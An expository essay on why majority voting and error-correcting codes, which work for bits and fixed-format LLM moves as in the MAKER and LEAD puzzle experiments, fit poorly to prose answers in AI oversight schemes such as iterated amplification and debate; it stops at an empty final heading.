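# Why natural-language answers lack the code structure that error correction requires

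## How error-correcting codes work, and why a tree of human answers would need one

An error-correcting code is a set of strings chosen so that a receiver can detect damage to a message and often repair it. The sender uses only strings from the set, so a received string outside the set must have been damaged. If the strings in the set differ enough from one another, only one of them is a plausible guess at what the sender meant. Mobile phones, DVDs, barcodes and spacecraft use such codes.

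Some AI safety researchers have proposed a method of supervising AI systems that would also need error correction. For tasks too large for any one person to judge, the method uses a tree of questions. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes those to other people or to models that imitate people, and builds an answer from their replies. The answers are all in ordinary prose. A large tree is bound to contain mistakes, and the obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and take the most common answer. That remedy comes from coding theory, where messages have a structure that prose mostly lacks.

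### Codewords, distance and the nearest match

Failures in two relay computers built by Bell Telephone Laboratories motivated Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950). The computers contained 8,900 relays between them, and two or three failed each day, about one failure in every two to three million operations. Self-checking circuits detected the failures, but the machines ran unattended at night, so a failure often stopped the computation until morning. Hamming wanted a machine that could correct the error and continue.

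He also explained why computers need this more than telephone exchanges do. An exchange has many more or less independent paths, and a fault on one of them causes an occasional wrong number. A digital computer usually has a single long path, so an undetected failure invalidates every operation after it.

A code is any set of strings of a fixed length n over a fixed alphabet, such as 0 and 1. The strings in the code are called codewords. The Hamming distance between two such strings is the number of positions in which they differ, so 00000 and 10001 are 2 apart. The minimum distance of a code, written d, is the smallest Hamming distance between any two different codewords. A decoder is a rule that turns any received string into a codeword, and the standard rule is to pick the nearest one.

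A code with minimum distance d can detect up to d − 1 errors, because changing that few symbols cannot turn one codeword into another. The damaged string is therefore not a codeword, so the receiver can detect the damage.

Correcting errors requires more distance between codewords than detecting them does. A code with minimum distance d can correct up to t = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors, which is half of d − 1, rounded down. Suppose the sender transmits a codeword c, at most t of its symbols change, and the string y arrives. If another codeword were as near to y as c is, it would take at most t changes to get from c to y and at most t more to reach the other codeword, so the two codewords would differ in at most 2t places. But 2t is no more than d − 1, and any two codewords differ in at least d places, so the nearest codeword to y must be c. Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2026), in *Essential Coding Theory*,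 prove that this limit is strict, because when a string lies midway between two codewords, no decoder can tell which one was sent.

A code's minimum distance, d, limits both error detection and correction, so correcting more errors means detecting fewer. Hamming noted that with d = 5, a receiver can correct two errors, correct one and detect up to three, or correct none and detect up to four. Missing symbols require less distance to correct than wrong ones. A receiver can fill in up to d − 1 missing symbols if it knows where they are.

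### Two codes that correct one error

The most obvious code is the repetition code, which sends each bit three times. Its codewords are 000 and 111, with d = 3. The decoder takes the majority, so 000, 001, 010 and 100 become 0 and the other four strings become 1. It therefore recovers the right bit after one flip but not after two. Gács (2008) uses the repetition code as his first example of a code in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*. He defines a code as a pair of functions, one to encode and one to decode, so the decoder is part of the code.

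How many errors the repetition code can correct depends on where they fall. Suppose a four-bit message is sent with each bit repeated three times. If errors can fall anywhere, the code is guaranteed to correct only one, because a second could fall in the same block of three and make the majority wrong. If no block has more than one error, the same decoder can correct four. Guruswami and colleagues use this example to separate two ways of modelling noise. Hamming's model allows any pattern of errors up to a fixed number, while in Claude Shannon's model each symbol flips independently with a fixed probability. Error correction requires some limit on the number of errors, since a channel that can change every symbol can turn any codeword into any other.

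The Hamming (7,4) code does the same job more cheaply. It carries four message bits in seven positions, where the repetition code needs twelve. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the message. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and the sender sets these so that each of three groups contains an even number of ones:

- first group: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- second group: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- third group: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

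Four message bits allow 16 combinations, so only 16 of the 128 seven-bit strings are codewords. Hamming called the other 112 "meaningless symbols". A receiver can recognise damage only because most strings are not codewords.

In Hamming's own example, the codeword 0111100 stands for the number 12. If the fifth position is flipped, the receiver gets 0111000 and counts the ones in each of three groups of positions. The count is odd in the first group, even in the second and odd in the third. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even, from the third group back to the first, gives 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the error. This works because Hamming assigned each position to groups according to the ones in its binary number, so the groups with odd counts identify the flipped position.

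This code has a minimum distance of 3, so if each codeword is grouped with the seven strings one flip away from it, no two groups overlap. The sixteen groups of eight contain all 128 possible strings, so every received string has exactly one nearest codeword.

Because of this packing, the decoder mistakes a double error for a single one. If positions 5 and 6 of the same codeword flip, the receiver gets 0111010. The checks point to position 3, so the decoder flips that bit and outputs 0101010, the codeword for 2. The receiver reads 2 instead of 12, with no sign of an error. Hamming's remedy was to add an eighth bit that makes the total number of ones even. This raises the minimum distance to 4, so the receiver can detect a double error, though it still can't correct it.

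### A tree of answers

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that no single person can demonstrate or evaluate, such as managing the security of a large computer network. The proposed method, iterated amplification, starts with a person and an untrained model. The person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers into a reply. The model then trains on the questions and replies, so that it learns to produce directly what the person needed help to write. This gives the person better help in the next round. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates the answers that an exponentially large team of copies of that person would give.

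Paul Christiano had earlier named the idealised version of this team HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put any question to a machine, which replies exactly as that person would if they too could consult the machine. The person is in effect consulting a copy of themselves, who consults further copies, and so on down. Any such arrangement is an answer tree. Each question-answering step is a node, the top question is the root, and the human at a node, or the model imitating a human, is the overseer.

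The non-profit Ought (2018) worked on a version with real people. Each subquestion went to a different user, in a workspace cut off from all the others, for a short time such as fifteen minutes. The users saw the question in front of them and the answers to whatever subquestions they chose to ask. Here is a small made-up tree of that kind, with the answers filled in:

- Can the town get through a 90-day drought on its reservoir? *Yes.*
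  - How much usable water does the reservoir hold? *700,000 cubic metres.*
  - How much water does the town use in a day? *6,000 cubic metres.*
    - How many people live in the town? *40,000.*
    - How much does each of them use in a day? *150 litres.*

Ninety days at 6,000 cubic metres a day comes to 540,000, and the reservoir holds more than that. Suppose the last overseer writes 250 litres per person instead. The town's daily use becomes 10,000 cubic metres, the town needs 900,000 for the drought, and the root answer changes to no, even though the people higher up did their arithmetic correctly. The person at the root is poorly placed to catch the error because they see only the town's total, not the figure per person. Hamming's worry about computers applies here too, because an error that nobody notices at one step becomes an input to the next.

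The experiments by Christiano and colleagues did not test this danger. They trained models on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. In one problem, the model had to apply the same shuffling of the numbers 1 to 64 repeatedly and report where a given number ended up. Every correct answer was one of those 64 numbers, anyone could see whether two answers agreed, and the algorithm standing in for the human performed consistently. The results showed that a model can learn from its own amplified answers. They provide little evidence about a tree in which people write paragraphs to each other, and the researchers stated clearly that they had not shown whether humans can break up interesting real-world tasks.

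### How errors add up

Suppose a tree has N nodes, each overseer errs with probability ε, the errors are independent, and a single wrong node spoils the root. The root is right only if all N nodes are, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. The chance of failure is

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If ε is 0.001, which would be very good for a human answering questions under time pressure, a tree with 1,000 nodes fails 63 percent of the time. Hamming did the same calculation for long strings of bits and found that when the length reaches one over the error rate, the chance that the whole string arrives intact is 1/e, or about 37 percent. With 10,000 nodes, the chance that every answer is right falls to about 1 in 22,000. That is not a big tree, since one in which every overseer asks ten subquestions passes 10,000 nodes at its fifth level.

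The assumption that one wrong node ruins everything is a worst case. An overseer who read that each resident used 15,000 litres a day would probably ask again, and many wrong details don't affect the conclusion. Suppose each overseer asks b subquestions, and a wrong subanswer spoils the answer above it only with probability q. The chance of error at a node is then at most ε plus bq times the chance of error one level down. If bq is less than 1, the chance of error never rises above ε/(1 − bq), however deep the tree goes. If bq is greater than 1, this bound grows by roughly a factor of bq with every level and soon exceeds 1, where it is no longer informative. With ten subquestions per node, keeping bq below 1 requires overseers to catch, or be unaffected by, more than nine in ten of the wrong answers they receive. That is possible for some kinds of question, but it is demanding for people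 who see only a small part of the problem. Ought had a similar concern about automating its workspaces. If the algorithms that stood in for people acted when they should have abstained, even a low rate of such mistakes could cascade.

Redundancy looks like the way out. Put every question to three overseers and pass on the answer that at least two of them give. A node now fails only if two or three of its overseers err, which has probability

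3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or about 3ε².

For ε = 0.001 this is about 3 in a million. If one bad node still makes the root wrong, using 30,000 answers instead of 10,000 for a tree of 10,000 nodes reduces its chance of failure from near certainty to about 3 percent. Five overseers per node would reduce it much further.

The vote has to happen at every node. Running three complete trees and comparing their final answers would not help, because all three would almost certainly be wrong. Gács argues that computers with unreliable parts need error correction in every part, because machines that compare results only from time to time will all have gone wrong in between. John von Neumann had worked on the same problem for circuits. Voting at every node also requires the three overseers there to work from the same subquestions and the same voted subanswers. If each overseer breaks up the question differently,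 the number of answers triples again at every level.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3 percent figure is calculated using the arithmetic of the repetition code. It holds only if the answers behave like that code's symbols, which means meeting five conditions.

1. *A finite answer set.* A receiver of the Hamming (7,4) code knows all 16 codewords before anything arrives, and knows that the remaining 112 strings are not among them. The question about how many people live in the town could have a list like that, if everyone rounded to the nearest thousand. The question "What should the town do about its water supply?" could not. It has any number of good answers, and almost any sensible sentence is a permissible reply, so no reply is recognisably damaged.

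2. *A test of sameness.* To count votes one must know which votes are for the same thing. With bits this is trivial. But suppose three overseers report that each resident uses "150 litres", "0.15 cubic metres" and "about 150, more in summer". The first two agree exactly and have hardly a character in common. Whether the third agrees with them depends on what the overseer above wants the number for.

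3. *A gap between admissible answers.* In either of the codes above, a single flip never turns one codeword into another. "150 litres" and "250 litres" differ in one character, both are believable, and they lead to opposite answers at the root. A small slip in prose can land on another perfectly acceptable answer, and then there is nothing to detect.

4. *Errors that are few and scattered.* The term 3ε² comes from multiplying ε by itself, which is legitimate only if one overseer's mistake makes the next one's no more likely. A badly worded question can mislead all three, and the vote then confirms the mistake. It does not take many such questions. If one in 10,000 misleads everybody, a tree of 10,000 nodes fails about 63 percent of the time on that account alone, no matter how many overseers vote.

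5. *A decoder that can be trusted.* The calculation treats counting the votes as free of error, as it nearly is when a circuit compares three bits. With three paragraphs, somebody has to read them and decide what the majority said. That reader is one more overseer, or a model standing in for one. If the reader errs once in a thousand times, the tree again has 10,000 places where a one-in-a-thousand mistake can enter, and the voting has gained nothing.

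## Repeating a question and voting when answers can be compared exactly

A computation is harder to protect from errors than a message because its data have to change, while a message only has to stay the same between encoding and decoding. A machine could decode its data, compute on them and encode the result, but the data would be unprotected during the computation. If a part failed then, the machine would encode the wrong result as if it were correct.

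*Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) showed that, for certain fixed amounts of redundancy, the chance that a memory built from unreliable parts fails can be made as small as one likes. An answer tree needs more than a memory, because each overseer combines several answers into a new one, and the protection against errors has to continue through that step.

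### Bundles of wires

John von Neumann worked out how to protect a computation from error in lectures at the California Institute of Technology. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) tre

ats error as "an essential part of the process". His method, multiplexing, replaces every wire in a circuit with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit, and every gate with a row of gates that each take one wire from each incoming bundle. With 100 wires to a bundle, 100 gates compute the same thing from 100 copies of the data. A bundle stands for 1 if nearly all its wires carry 1.

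The computing stage increases the share of wrong wires. If 1 percent of the wires are wrong in each of two incoming bundles, up to 2 percent can be wrong in the outgoing one, plus any errors the gates add. After enough stages the bundle would be noise. Von Neumann therefore followed each computing stage with a restoring stage, which takes wires in random groups of three and feeds each group into a majority organ, a gate that outputs the value carried by at least two of its three inputs. The circuit then copies the outputs to bring the bundle back to full size.

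The majority organs are unreliable too. Let x be the share of wrong wires in a bundle, and ε the chance that a majority organ outputs the opposite of what it should. If the errors are independent, three wires have a wrong majority with probability 3x² − 2x³, and the share of wrong wires after one restoring stage is

x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

If ε = 0.01 and 10 percent of the wires in a bundle are wrong, one restoring stage reduces that share to 3.7 percent, a second to 1.4 percent and a third to about 1.06 percent. The organs keep adding mistakes of their own, so the share never falls below 1 percent, but it doesn't grow.

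The formula also shows how much noise the method can tolerate. A bundle with half its wires wrong carries no information, and x = 1/2 always gives x′ = 1/2. Near that point, each restoring stage multiplies the distance from one half by 3(1 − 2ε)/2. If this factor is above 1, a slight majority for the right value grows. If it is below 1, the majority shrinks toward an even split. The factor equals 1 at ε = 1/6, so the method works only when ε is below 1/6.

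Later work showed that 1/6 is a limit for more than this particular circuit. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) credits Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller with establishing the threshold for formulas whose gates have three inputs. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to at most one other gate, so it has the shape of a tree. William Evans and Leonard Schulman found the threshold for gates with any odd number of inputs k:

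β = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The threshold is about 23 percent for five inputs and 27 percent for seven.

An overseer error rate of one in a thousand is far below all of these limits, so if overseers' answers behaved like bits, an answer tree of any size could in principle be reliable. The construction also partly works around the unreliable decoder. In a bundle, many majority organs each read a different group of three, so an organ that fails spoils only a small part of the bundle. A tree could imitate this by assigning 100 overseers to every question, each of whom reads three randomly chosen answers to every subquestion. Only the root would still need a single reader.

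Once voting inside a tree has made the whole computation right more often than not, repeating the computation and voting on the results also helps. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) notes that the error probability of a majority vote over n complete runs then falls exponentially with n.

All this depends on independent errors, which is why von Neumann chose the groups of three at random. When a majority organ fails, every copy of its output is wrong. If the next stage put those copies in the same group, its majority would be wrong too. In *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation*, Cruikshank and Jacobs (2016) found a fixed wiring that avoids this. They arrange 81 copies of a bit in a four-dimensional grid, three to a side, and take majorities along each direction in turn. They calculated that with gates that fail 0.4 percent of the time, the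 protected bit would have an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

Voting among neighbours can do much worse. Gács describes a long row of cells that should all hold 0, with a large block of 1s in the middle. A cell at the edge of the block has 1s on one side and 0s on the other, and the nearby values don't show which side is wrong. In one dimension, noisy machines that rely on majority votes among neighbours eventually lose the data they store.

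Von Neumann analysed only bits, but *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) applies his method of alternating between computing and correcting to symbols with more than two possible values. Answers therefore don't have to be yes or no, but they must still come from a fixed list.

### Why a cheaper code does not do the job

A bundle is a repetition code, which adds a lot of redundancy. The Hamming (7,4) code adds less, which raises the question of whether a machine could compute directly on its codewords.

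A machine can perform some operations directly on codewords. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary and has the codeword 0111100, while 2 is 0010 and has the codeword 0101010. Writing 1 wherever the two binary numbers differ and 0 elsewhere gives 1110, or 14. Applying the same operation to the two codewords gives 0010110, which is the codeword for 14.

Now suppose the machine should compute the logical AND, which is 1 only where both numbers have a 1. The right result is 0000. Applying AND to the codewords gives 0101000, which is not a codeword. The nearest codeword is 0101010, so the decoder outputs 2 instead of 0, even though every part of the machine worked perfectly. A repetition code avoids this problem because each position holds a complete copy of the data, so a machine can do any logical operation on each copy separately and end up with copies of the right result.

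Simon (2011), in *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations*, recounts the search for something better. Peter Elias asked in 1958 whether computation could have what Shannon had found for communication, namely codes that make errors as rare as one likes while keeping the rate above some positive number. The rate is the number of message bits divided by the number of bits in the codeword. Elias obtained the first negative results, and W. Wesley Peterson and Michael Rabin (1959) and Shmuel Winograd (1962) took them further. For some logical operations, including AND, they showed that no code can compute reliably at a positive rate under these conditions:

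- the encoder handles each input separately, without seeing the other
- the machine works on the codewords bit by bit
- the decoder is one-to-one, so that different outputs of the machine always give different results.

The conditions are meant to ensure that the noisy machine does the computation. Without them, a perfect encoder could compute the answer itself and send it through the machine as an ordinary message, or a perfect decoder could recover the inputs and compute the answer afterwards. Rudolf Ahlswede later found that the decoder matters most. If the map from results back to codewords is one-to-one and monotonic (changing a 0 to a 1 in the result never changes a 1 to a 0 in the codeword), the rate must fall towards zero as the codewords get longer.

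The rate of a repetition code falls to zero in this way, as 1/n for n copies. The theorems show that every code under those conditions needs a great deal of redundancy, but they leave open whether some other code needs less than repetition does. They therefore don't establish that repetition is the natural code for arbitrary human reasoning, even though such reasoning includes AND and much else. Simon also stresses that the results do not rule out a positive rate in general. If the encoder may handle the inputs together, one can define a capacity for noisy computation and prove coding theorems for it. Particular operations can also have efficient codes of their own, as addition does when the machine works with remainders.

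A more practical reason to prefer repetition for people is that every overseer receives the original question. In a Hamming code, some overseers would hold check bits and would have to work only from the fact that an even number of certain other answers were yes. No one could plan a town's water supply that way. But repetition still needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same, and theorems about bits don't provide one.

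### A million moves without an error

Language models can serve as unreliable components, and in one experiment their answers could be compared as easily as bits. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575, and the researchers wanted every move to be correct.

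Each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model must reply with the next move and the resulting position, each in a set format. A program copies the position into the prompt for the next move, so the prompt doesn't need to include the long history of the game.

The program asks for each move several times, until one reply has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues call this first-to-ahead-by-k voting. Two replies count as the same only if they match exactly. This works because the format allows only one way to write each move, so differences in wording can't split the vote.

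If a reply is too long or malformed, the program discards it and asks again. The researchers at first used a program to repair malformed replies, but they noticed that bad formatting often meant the model had become confused earlier, so a repaired reply was more likely to be a wrong vote.

How large must k be? Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Voting ends when one answer is k votes ahead. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and say it contains j wrong votes and j + k right ones. Its probability is p^(j+k) (1 − p)^j. If every vote in the sequence is swapped, the wrong answer wins instead, with probability p^j (1 − p)^(j+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the chances of a right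 and a wrong result are in the ratio p^k to (1 − p)^k, and the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

A task with s steps then succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

Suppose the model is right 99 percent of the time. Over 1,048,575 steps, requiring a lead of two votes leaves almost no chance of success. A lead of three gives about a 34 percent chance, and a lead of four about 99 percent. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong result at any one step about 99 times less likely.

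This is why long tasks need only slightly more voting than short ones. For the whole task to succeed with probability t, the number of steps times ((1 − p)/p)^k must be no more than about ln(1/t). Solving for k gives

k ≈ (ln s + ln(1/ln(1/t))) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up. The length of the task appears only as ln s. With p = 0.99, raising k by one is enough for a task 99 times as long. The expected number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), so the total cost grows as s ln s.

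The cost grows much faster if each call has to do more. A call that makes m moves gives exactly the right answer only if all m are right, which happens with probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of the whole task rises roughly by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). With p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000. A paragraph of prose also contains many small choices, which is one reason two overseers almost never write the same paragraph.

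The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the full run because they estimated that it would be cheaper overall than stronger models, given error rates and prices. They aimed for a 95 percent chance of success, for which the formula gave k = 3. They discarded replies longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The first three votes settled the great majority of steps, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round, though one step took 18 rounds.

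That step suggests that errors were not perfectly independent. In two separate runs over the same sample of 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. If errors were independent, the first two votes in the full puzzle should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. The number was much higher when the researchers accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones. Discarding such replies reduced it but had little effect on the average error rate. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. These long replies were rare, but they tended to occur at the same steps, which made both votes more likely to be wrong there.

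MAKER worked because the task met the conditions that the repetition code needs. The possible moves formed a short list, a simple program could compare replies and count votes without error, and the mistakes were scattered widely enough. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so every step had exactly one right answer and the model only had to carry out instructions. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution and distinguish it from insight, which is coming up with plans and ideas. They expect steps that need insight to produce replies that do not match exactly, and have made only preliminary experiments with a version of MAKER for such steps. Most questions in an answer tree need insight, since overseers have to decide how to break up a problem as well as carry out the pieces.

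### Steps where most replies are wrong

The voting formula requires p to be above one half. More exactly, the right answer has to be more common than any single wrong one. An average error rate of one in a thousand does not guarantee this at every step.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbe (2026) found a puzzle where the condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty cell between them. The checkers change sides by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. They supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and used MAKER's voting rule. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the method failed beyond n = 11, however many votes they took.

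They then measured the error rate at each step. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed below 8 percent at every step. In Checkers Jumping it was close to zero at most steps, but from n = 12 onward a few steps had error rates above 50 percent. The newer GPT-5.2 had similar peaks at n = 15.

Voting lowers accuracy at a step where most replies agree on the same wrong answer. If 40 percent of replies are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of accepting the right answer from 40 percent to 23 percent, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to less than 2 percent. The error then becomes permanent, because the next call receives only the current position, which contains no sign of the mistake.

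The models mostly chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. When a checker joined a long block of its own colour, o4-mini tended to leave out one red checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbe suggest that numbering each checker might help, but they did not test this. These mistakes changed the length of the row. A board with 13 checkers of each colour always has 27 cells, so a program that counted the cells could reject a row of 26 without computing the right move. This is error detection in Hamming's sense, since the damaged row lies outside the set of permitted strings. Voting does not include this check, so the short row counts as one more candidate.

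Pushkin and Abbe's own remedy, also called LEAD, predicts the difficult step from several starting positions. At each step, the system asks the model for a single move several times and accepts the result if all the replies agree. If they disagree, it asks the model to play eight moves ahead from the current position and from one or two positions earlier in the game. It discards any continuation that contradicts moves already made. It then counts each remaining continuation's prediction for the current step as a vote, until one prediction leads by three votes.

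The percentages below show how often each version completed the whole puzzle, with continuations from the current position and the two before it:

| Version | o4-mini, n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 | GPT-5.2, n = 13 | n = 14 | n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96 | 56 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Playing no further than the current step | 100 | 36 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Without discarding contradictory continuations | 96 | 52 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
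| Starting only from the current position | 96 | 4 | 0 | 72 | 92 | 60 |

The earlier starting positions make the largest difference. Without them, o4-mini never finished the puzzle at n = 13. At the hardest step for GPT-5.2 at n = 15, the model was right half the time when it started from the position just before, and always right when it started two moves earlier and played through. The vote succeeds because different starting positions give the model different questions.

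Agreement among replies was a poor sign that a step was easy. On the largest puzzles, with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and the open model Qwen3-235B-Thinking at n = 16, all the replies gave the same wrong position so often that the usual number of first votes would have brought success close to zero. Pushkin and Abbe increased that number to 70, which made false agreement rarer and sent more steps to the look-ahead vote. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten, 17 replies will all agree on it about 17 percent of the time, and 70 replies less than 0.1 percent of the time.

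LEAD uses considerably more tokens than plain voting. It also depends on features of the puzzle that most questions lack. The puzzle's rules connect each position to the next, so there is always another route to the same step, and predictions from different routes can be compared exactly.

### Systematic error in human answers

Human overseers also find some steps difficult. We can model an overseer as a function that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. Asking the question many times reveals the most probable answer. This answer is right if people err only through carelessness, but if the question misleads most people, more votes only make the mistake look better supported. The answer tree can then reach the truth only through different questions.

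The same difficulty arises in debate, a related method of supervision in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and people answer the small questions that the argument finally depends on. We can assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Assuming that they answer every question correctly would be too strong.

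The rules of debate can take this into account. Suppose Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and replace the human answers to those questions with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that still works after any such replacement.

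In the example of the town's reservoir, Alice's case fails if Bob can rewrite the figure for daily use per person. To prevent this, she would need a second way to establish the town's total use, such as the waterworks' records, and the number of changes Bob is allowed would have to be too small to alter both. Her argument must still hold under any pattern of errors up to a fixed size, just as a codeword must stay recoverable in Hamming's model of noise. The redundancy comes from using several lines of argument instead of collecting several answers to one question.

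The rule is hard to put into practice because Bob's set of questions would be far too large to write down. One solution is to save a copy of Bob before the debate begins and ask the copy, about each question separately, whether to reject the human answer. Resetting the copy after each question stops it from adjusting its choices based on earlier questions. Testing it on questions drawn from μ shows whether it stays within its allowance. But the copy would have to work out a great deal about the debate before it happened. It might be possible to build up the copy's choices gradually as the debate proceeds, but different branches can contain overlapping questions, and it is unclear how to divide the allowance among the branches.

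The choice of μ also matters. It could describe the questions people normally meet or the questions trained debaters put to them. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that almost never come up in ordinary life, and people could get all of these wrong while still being wrong on less than a fraction ε of ordinary questions. The debaters' questions are easy to record, but if μ describes them, it is harder to justify the assumption that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

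There is also no direct way to measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. Larger teams with more expertise and time could answer a sample again, which would give some idea of the error rate. One could also raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it a little. This finds the largest allowance the system can tolerate, which may be smaller than the fraction of questions people actually get wrong.

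Even a small and accurate ε may give Bob too much power, because few possible questions bear on any one dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether a computer program ever stops running, and they can consult a perfect oracle for such questions instead of people. With μ spread evenly over all programs, the questions relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the total. If Bob chooses his set after learning what the dispute is about, he can rewrite the answers to all the relevant questions, and Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle.

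## The redundancy of language protects the wording, not the meaning

Written English, like an error-correcting code, contains a lot of redundancy. Anyone who reads "The town has enuogh watr for the drougt" knows what the writer meant. Shannon measured this redundancy in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951).

Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the right letter after each wrong guess. In a typical run, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly. Letters that a reader can guess add little information. Shannon pointed out that a twin who would make all the same guesses could rebuild the whole passage from just the letters the first guesser had missed.

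A letter picked at random from 26 equally likely letters carries 4.7 bits of information. Shannon estimated that English carries about 2.3 bits per letter when patterns across eight letters are taken into account, which makes it about 50 percent redundant. For readers who know the previous 100 letters, he estimated about one bit per letter (the experiments gave bounds of 0.6 and 1.3) and a redundancy of roughly 75 percent. In the Hamming (7,4) code, three of every seven bits are check bits, a redundancy of 43 percent. Sending every bit three times gives 67 percent. By the 75 percent estimate, English has more redundancy than either code.

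### What a reader can repair

A reader who corrects a typo is working as a decoder. Suppose the text y arrives, and the reader wonders whether the writer meant x. The best guess is the x that maximises

P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) is the probability that the writer would want to write x, and P(y | x) is the probability that slips would turn x into y. Language models are well suited to this because they estimate how probable each word is after the words before it. For "watr", the choice is easy. Almost nobody means to write "watr", and a single missing letter turns "water" into it.

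In the drought example, the overseer wrote "250 litres" where the right figure was 150. If a reader thinks beforehand that 150 is twice as likely as 250, and one figure in 1,000 contains a slip, then it is about 500 times as likely that the writer meant 250 as that the writer meant 150 and slipped. The reader therefore leaves the figure alone. To prompt a correction, 150 would have to be about 1,000 times as likely as 250 beforehand. A reader would query "15,000 litres" because that figure is so unlikely to be what the writer meant. But a decoder that relies so heavily on expectations will also "correct" answers that are surprising and true.

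Shannon's guessers went wrong most often at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought could branch. The text carries the most information at those points. Answers, too, carry the most information where they are hardest to predict, and the overseer above has little reason to ask a subquestion whose answer it can predict. When yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the word that decides between them carries a full bit, and the grammar of the surrounding sentence fits either.

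Writers can add more useful redundancy by giving reasons. "Yes, because 700,000 cubic metres at 6,000 a day lasts 116 days" would look odd if the first word were "No", and a reader could check the division. This helps the reader catch a word or number written by accident. But if an overseer sincerely believes that the town uses 10,000 cubic metres a day and writes "No, because 700,000 cubic metres at 10,000 a day lasts only 70 days", the reader can't detect the error from the answer alone, because the answer is consistent.

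In coding terms, the overseer chose the wrong message for the second answer, and it reached the reader undamaged. Hamming's code can't catch a wrongly chosen message either, but it does make a small fault in the wires unlikely to turn one number into another. Prose lacks even that protection, because a false sentence is as much a part of the language as a true one, and changing one word is often enough to turn a true sentence into a false one.

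### One word apart, or ten

Hamming distance compares only strings of equal length. For sentences of different lengths, the natural substitute is edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sentence into the other. Each row below gives an answer about the town's water, a version one edit away that changes the meaning, and a paraphrase that keeps the meaning closely enough for most purposes.

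| Answer | One edit away | Paraphrase | Edits from answer to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reservoir will last until the rains come. | The reservoir will not last until the rains come. | The town has enough stored water to get through the drought. | 10 |
| All of the wells are contaminated. | None of the wells are contaminated. | Every borehole is polluted. | 6 |
| Residents may drink the water after boiling it. | Residents may drink the water before boiling it. | Tap water is safe once boiled. | 8 |
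| Daily use is 6,000 cubic metres. | Daily use is 60,000 cubic metres. | The town gets through six million litres every 24 hours. | 10 |

The distance between two answers is not a reliable measure of how much they differ in meaning, because answers with almost the same wording can contradict each other and answers with no words in common can agree.

If the admissible answers include both "all" and "none", the minimum distance is one word, and a receiver can't be sure of detecting even a single wrong word. The receiver will still notice most random damage, because most strings of letters are not English. But a change that produces another English sentence can go undetected, and people who misremember, misread or miscalculate nearly always produce one.

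Hamming's code has no paraphrases, because each number has only one codeword. Suppose three overseers give the three answers in the first row. Two of them think the reservoir will last. A program that groups answers by edit distance would put the first two together, though they contradict each other, and treat the third as the outlier. To count the votes properly, the program would need a test for whether two answers mean the same thing, or a measure of distance that follows meaning more closely than edit distance does.

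### Digital letters

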